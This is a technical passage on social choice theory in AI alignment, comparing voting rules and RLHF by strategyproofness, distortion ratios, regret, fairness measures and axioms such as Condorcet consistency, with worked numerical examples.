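All these methods assume honest answers, but someone who wants to influence a model may have a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for linear utilities, assuming the developer collects a separate report of each person's preferences.

Adding up reported utilities encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose 60 people prefer x to y by 0.1 each, and 40 prefer y to x by 0.5 each. The totals are 6 for x and 20 for y, so y is the better response. If the 60 claim a difference of 1 each, their total rises to 60 and x wins.

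To analyse such incentives, Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model by its *impact*. For each question users will ask, they take the difference in features between two possible responses and multiply it by the model's probability of giving the first response minus 1/2. The impact is the average of this product over all questions. A person's gain from the model, compared with choosing responses by coin toss, is a linear function of the model's impact. The possible impacts form a convex set, so choosing a model becomes a linear optimisation problem.

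In this setting, a method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Two simple methods qualify:

- The developer can hold a separate majority vote on each question. Only the direction of a person's preference counts, so exaggerating can't help her.
- The developer can use random dictatorship, drawing one person and training the model to follow her preferences.

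Neither accounts for how strongly people feel. In the example, the majority vote elects x even if everyone is honest, and the group loses 14 units of utility.

A single chatbot model can have the same expected effect as random dictatorship without anyone having to draw a dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF data can produce such a model if people always choose the response they prefer and each person provides the same share of the answers to every question. The fitted reward then reproduces people's average choices, so a person moves the model as far as possible in their favour by answering honestly. The argument requires the model to give each response with the probability that the fit predicts, so it no longer applies once developers train the model further towards high rewards, as they usually do.

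The impact framework can also protect groups. Each person's gain is linear in the impact, so a limit on how much any person or group may lose is another linear constraint. The developer can then maximise total welfare within those limits. But this requires people to report how strongly they feel, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

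## How much should a worst-case ratio count in choosing a rule?

How the rules rank on their known bounds depends on which model of people's preferences produced those bounds. A committee or a developer who chooses the rule with the lowest bound could therefore choose a different rule under a different model. A dash in this table marks an unknown value.

| Rule | Unit-sum utilities, exact rankings | Metric costs, exact rankings | Bradley–Terry choices, β = 4.6 | Metric costs, noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
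|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 + m²/2 | 2m − 1 | – | order m |
| Borda | unbounded | 2m − 1 | 3.15 to 5.50 | at most a constant |
| Copeland | unbounded | 5 | 2.34 to 5.50 | at most 2 |
| Maximal lotteries | unbounded | 3 | 2.34 | – |

With unit-sum utilities, plurality is the only one of the four rules with a finite bound. Maximal lotteries has no finite bound because it always elects a strict Condorcet winner, even one that gives every voter zero utility. Plurality loses this advantage under metric costs.

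Plurality has no entry for Bradley–Terry choices because pairwise comparisons don't show first choices. If people instead named a favourite with probabilities proportional to e^(βu), a hand calculation suggests that plurality would do badly. Suppose there are very many alternatives, everyone values y at a tiny amount u, and a share f of people value x at 1 while the rest value it at 0. The votes for x and y are roughly in the ratio 1 + 98f to 1 + 4.6u, so x can win even when its average utility, f, is only about 1/21 of y's, u.

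Gölz and colleagues regard the first column as a major drawback of utilitarian distortion, because it favours a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard. As the earlier Borda example showed, the infinite values disappear once people choose at random between options they value equally.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the metric model also has a weakness, because it requires two people who both like x to roughly agree about y. That is less reasonable for a chatbot's answers than for the site of a library, because one user may like an answer for its brevity and another for its jokes. Cai and colleagues concede that the metric assumption may seem a curious choice, but argue that the rule isn't given the metric, so its choice has to be nearly optimal in every metric that fits the rankings.

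A group that cannot decide between the models has some reason to prefer maximal lotteries. Their distortion is infinite in only one case, and that result depends on exact rankings of equally worthless alternatives.

### Where zero lies

Even within one model, a ratio depends on which level of utility counts as zero. In the earlier election where every pair tied, the best alternative had an average utility of 0.0229 and the others had 0.0098, with β = 4.6. Now replace every utility u by 0.5 + 0.5u and double β. All differences in utility halve, so every choice keeps the same probability, and no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two descriptions. But the averages are now 0.511 and 0.505, and the ratio falls from 2.34 to about 1.01. (This calculation is not in Gölz and colleagues' paper, though it uses their model.)

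Costs have the same problem. In the tied election that gives deterministic rules their lower bound of 3, the average costs are 3/4 and 1/4. If every voter also has a fixed cost of 1 whatever the outcome, the averages become 7/4 and 5/4, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.4.

Sometimes zero has a clear meaning, such as no money saved or no distance travelled. Where it does not, one can still prove the bound on the least favourable scale and then convert it to another scale. Suppose nobody's utility can fall below 0.5 on the new scale. NLHF's guarantee of 2.34 applies on the old scale, where the worst possible averages are 1 for the best policy and 0.427 for the trained one. These become 1 and 0.713 on the new scale, so the ratio there is at most 1.40. The guarantee still holds, but one cannot tell from 2.34 alone how much better off users could be.

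### Regret instead of a ratio

*Additive regret* avoids the problem. It is the largest possible difference between the best alternative's welfare and the winner's, so adding a constant to everyone's utilities does not change it. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy, 2018) recounts that researchers have used both regret and distortion to judge rules that elect committees.

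With unit-sum utilities, the regret of electing w is S from the earlier formula for distortion, 1 + m × S ÷ F. It is the most that the voters who prefer some rival to w can lose in total. Regret therefore ignores F, the number of first places, which was what made Borda and Copeland look so bad. For the 21-voter profile, the two measures compare as follows:

| Winner | Distortion | Regret per voter |
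|---|---|---|
| A (plurality) | 6.0 | 0.48 |
| B (Borda) | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| C (Copeland) | 6.7 | 0.40 |
| D | infinite | 0.63 |

The Condorcet winner C now beats the Condorcet loser A, as most theorists would want. In the three-voter election where everyone ranked b second, b has infinite distortion but the lowest regret. Its regret is 0.33 per voter, compared with 0.44 for each of the others.

More generally, a Condorcet winner's regret is at most 1/2 per voter, because at most half the voters prefer any given rival, and each of them loses at most 1. An even split between two favourites shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee less. Plurality also guarantees 1/2, but Borda can do much worse. In the earlier example where nine of ten voters backed X, Borda could elect an alternative with a regret of 0.9. Condorcet winners therefore do much better when judged by regret instead of the ratio,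 but Borda still does badly.

Regret requires a fixed unit of utility, but not the fixed zero that a ratio requires. Multiplying all utilities by ten also multiplies regret by ten. Costs in the metric model have no natural unit, so worst-case regret there is infinite. Regret also treats a rise in average utility from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.91, which may be wrong if zero means that people get nothing useful.

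### Adding up different people's utilities

Both measures add one person's utility to another's. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* assumes without argument that utilities can be compared across people. *The Sign Estimator* justifies the sum with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Roughly, the group's value for a gamble can depend only on the members' values for it, and since all these values are linear in the probabilities, the dependence must be linear too.

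Neither the theorem nor people's choices determine the weights. Doubling all of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices, but if Ann gains 1 from x and Ben gains 0.8 from y, it moves the highest total from x to y. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who chooses for the group without knowing which member she will turn out to be. She would maximise average utility, but first she has to judge whether being Ann with x is better than being Ben with y, which is the comparison in dispute. Amartya Sen and others also objected that numbers describing a person's choices between gambles need not measure how well her life goes.

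Distortion bounds are at least robust to mistakes in the weights. Suppose the right weights lie between 1 and R, and a rule with distortion d weights everyone equally.

1. The best alternative's weighted welfare is at most R times its unweighted welfare.
2. Its unweighted welfare is at most d times the winner's.
3. The winner's unweighted welfare is no more than its weighted welfare.

The distortion with the right weights is therefore at most R × d. If nobody should count more than twice as much as anyone else (R = 2), NLHF's bound rises from 2.34 to 4.7. The stable lottery rule has the further advantage that its bound is the same for all three usual ways of scaling utilities. These bounds are still no use to someone who thinks comparing different people's utilities is meaningless.

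### How typical the worst cases are

A worst case may require preferences that no real group has. Political scientists and voting reformers more often simulate many elections and report an average. Their usual measure is *social utility efficiency*, which Robert Weber introduced under another name in 1977:

> efficiency = (average welfare of the winner − average welfare of a random alternative) ÷ (average welfare of the best alternative − average welfare of a random alternative)

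On this measure, a rule that always elects the best alternative scores 100%, and a random draw scores 0%. Shifting or rescaling everyone's utilities together does not change the score, so utilities do not need a fixed zero or unit.

The same rule can look very different under the three ways of scoring. Suppose 1,000 voters draw their utilities for two alternatives independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The better alternative has an average welfare of about 505.1, the majority winner about 504.2 and a random pick 500. Majority rule therefore has an efficiency of about 82% and a ratio of about 1.002, while its worst-case distortion with unit-sum utilities is 3.

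*Beyond the worst case* (2023) also draws utilities independently from a common distribution, and concludes that all voting rules have high distortion on average. This cannot hold for every distribution, because with uniform utilities and many voters, all alternatives have nearly equal total utility, and even a random choice has a ratio close to 1. The average ratio can be high only if large utilities are rare. When every utility is either 0 or 1, the paper finds that asking each voter for a single number is enough to make average distortion approximately optimal.

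Simulations that place voters and candidates in a space rank some familiar rules differently than the metric bounds do. Plurality and Borda have the same metric distortion, but Samuel Merrill's 1984 study, with up to ten candidates, put Borda near the top for efficiency and plurality at the bottom. In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 methods and found that Condorcet methods and Borda did best, with plurality and the single transferable vote well behind. One reason not to dismiss the worst case is that a party might deliberately run the many similar candidates that make Borda fail, a situation that a simulation with randomly placed candidates will almost never include.

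Per-profile distortion is a compromise that takes the ballots as given. In the 21-voter election, it is 6 for plurality and 2.1 for random dictatorship, compared with worst cases of 9 and 3 over all profiles with four alternatives. Ebadian and colleagues report running times but not distortion for the real profiles they tested. There is little evidence from actual ratings, though NLHF's ratio for the whole population in the coffee study was close to 1.

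Average performance is a reasonable guide for a training method that will run on millions of prompts, as long as its errors do not repeatedly affect the same people. The worst case deserves more weight when a group is making a single decision that it cannot reverse.

### When a good average hides unfairness

Suppose one alternative costs two people 1 and 3, and another costs them 2 each. The totals are equal, so distortion does not distinguish between them, although most people would call the second fairer. Goel and colleagues use a stricter measure, the *fairness ratio*. For each k, it divides the sum of the k largest individual costs under the winner by the smallest such sum under any alternative, and the fairness ratio is the largest of these results. When k is the number of voters, this compares total costs, as distortion does. When k is 1, it compares only the costs to the worst-off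 person under each alternative. In the example, the first alternative's ratio is 3/2 for k = 1 and 4/4 for k = 2, so its fairness ratio is 1.5.

Goel and colleagues prove that in a metric space, any alternative's fairness ratio is at most its distortion plus 2. To see where the 2 comes from, let D be the distance between the winner W and the best alternative X, and suppose a share p of the voters prefer W to X.

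1. Nobody pays more than D extra for W, so the k largest costs rise by at most kD.
2. Each voter who prefers W is at least D/2 from X. If there are fewer than k such voters, the k largest costs of X add up to at least pnD/2.
3. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2k/(pn), which is at most 1 + 2/p. If there are k or more such voters, it is at most 3.

The corresponding bound on distortion was 2/p − 1, which is 2 lower. Plurality Veto has a distortion of 3, so its fairness ratio is at most 5. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* shows that Copeland's fairness ratio is also at most 5 and random dictatorship's is at most 3. So in a metric space, a rule with low distortion cannot leave the worst-off much worse off than necessary.

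There is no such protection when utilities don't come from a metric, as in the earlier example where 80% of people valued only x and 20% only y. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, who devised the stable lottery rule, studied *proportional fairness* for such cases. To compare a chosen lottery with a rival, they divide each person's utility from the rival by that person's utility from the chosen lottery, then average over everyone. The chosen lottery's score is the highest average that any rival reaches, and 1 is ideal. In the example, choosing x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time scores 1, but average utility is 0.68, down from 0.8 when x is always chosen.

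Each person's utility appears on both sides of a division, so her unit cancels out and nobody has to compare people. With known utilities, the lottery that maximises the product of everyone's utilities scores 1. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues proved that with rankings alone, the best possible score is of order log m. A short argument gives a bound of 2 ln(m + 1):

1. A voter's utility from a lottery is at least her utility for x times the probability that the lottery picks x or something she ranks higher. Her ratio for x is therefore at most 1 divided by that probability.
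2. By the minimax theorem, one can assume that the opponent reveals the rival lottery first, as in the proof for stable lotteries.
3. The rule answers by copying the rival lottery half the time and drawing uniformly the other half. Going down any voter's ranking, her average ratio is then at most twice the area under the curve 1/(t + 1/m) between t = 0 and t = 1, which is 2 ln(m + 1).

For five alternatives the bound is 3.6, so no other lottery can raise the utility of everyone in half the population by a factor of more than 7.2.

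Comparisons reveal much less about fairness when each comes from a different person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities is higher for the first. If each person makes only one comparison, the two responses tie, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so no method can tell which is better by a more egalitarian standard.

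### Axioms as a second test

Axioms don't require utilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses them to argue against RLHF, with a vote on colours as its example. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Borda gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained with RLHF would favour red, even though a majority ranks blue first.

Here blue is the better choice by both distortion and the majority axiom. Choosing blue has a distortion of 3 with unit-sum utilities and 2.33 with metric costs, compared with 5.5 and 4 for red. The example also shows a second defect. Everyone ranks green directly below red, and without green, blue would win by three votes to two. If red and green were two wordings of one answer, adding the worse wording would have changed the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that RLHF has this sensitivity to near-copies,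 while maximal lotteries is immune to exact copies but not to approximate ones. One proposed fix gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors when fitting the reward, but developers then have to decide which responses count as close.

Axioms can also describe the kinds of options a method tends to choose, which a ratio cannot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links Borda's tendency to choose broadly acceptable options to models that give safe, average answers. A developer may want to know about this tendency even if the average user loses little by it.

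Whether RLHF satisfies an axiom can depend on how the developer collects labels. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF is Condorcet consistent when only one person labels each pair. If every pair appears once, its single label counts as the majority preference, and the fitted rewards follow Copeland's rule. But if 60% of users prefer x to y, a randomly chosen user will pick y 40% of the time, so RLHF may violate the axiom for the users' preferences even though it satisfies it for the recorded labels.

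The two tests conflict in the earlier near-tied election, where the alternative with the highest total utility was a Condorcet loser. Someone who cares about total welfare should give up the axiom against electing Condorcet losers in that case, but someone who doubts that utilities can be compared between people has no reason to.

Unanimity is harder to give up. If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward should rank the preferred response higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda and RLHF both meet this condition, RLHF when every response can have its own reward. But real reward models use the same parameters for all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fit can reverse a unanimous preference under the usual loss and many others. The fit depends most on the differences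 that matter in most comparisons, so it may get a rarer one wrong.

Such a reversal always lowers average utility, but the loss may be too small to change a distortion ratio much. The main distortion bounds for RLHF also assume unrestricted rewards, which rules these reversals out. A developer can check for them without knowing anyone's utilities by collecting pairs on which all annotators agree and counting how often the reward model ranks them the other way.
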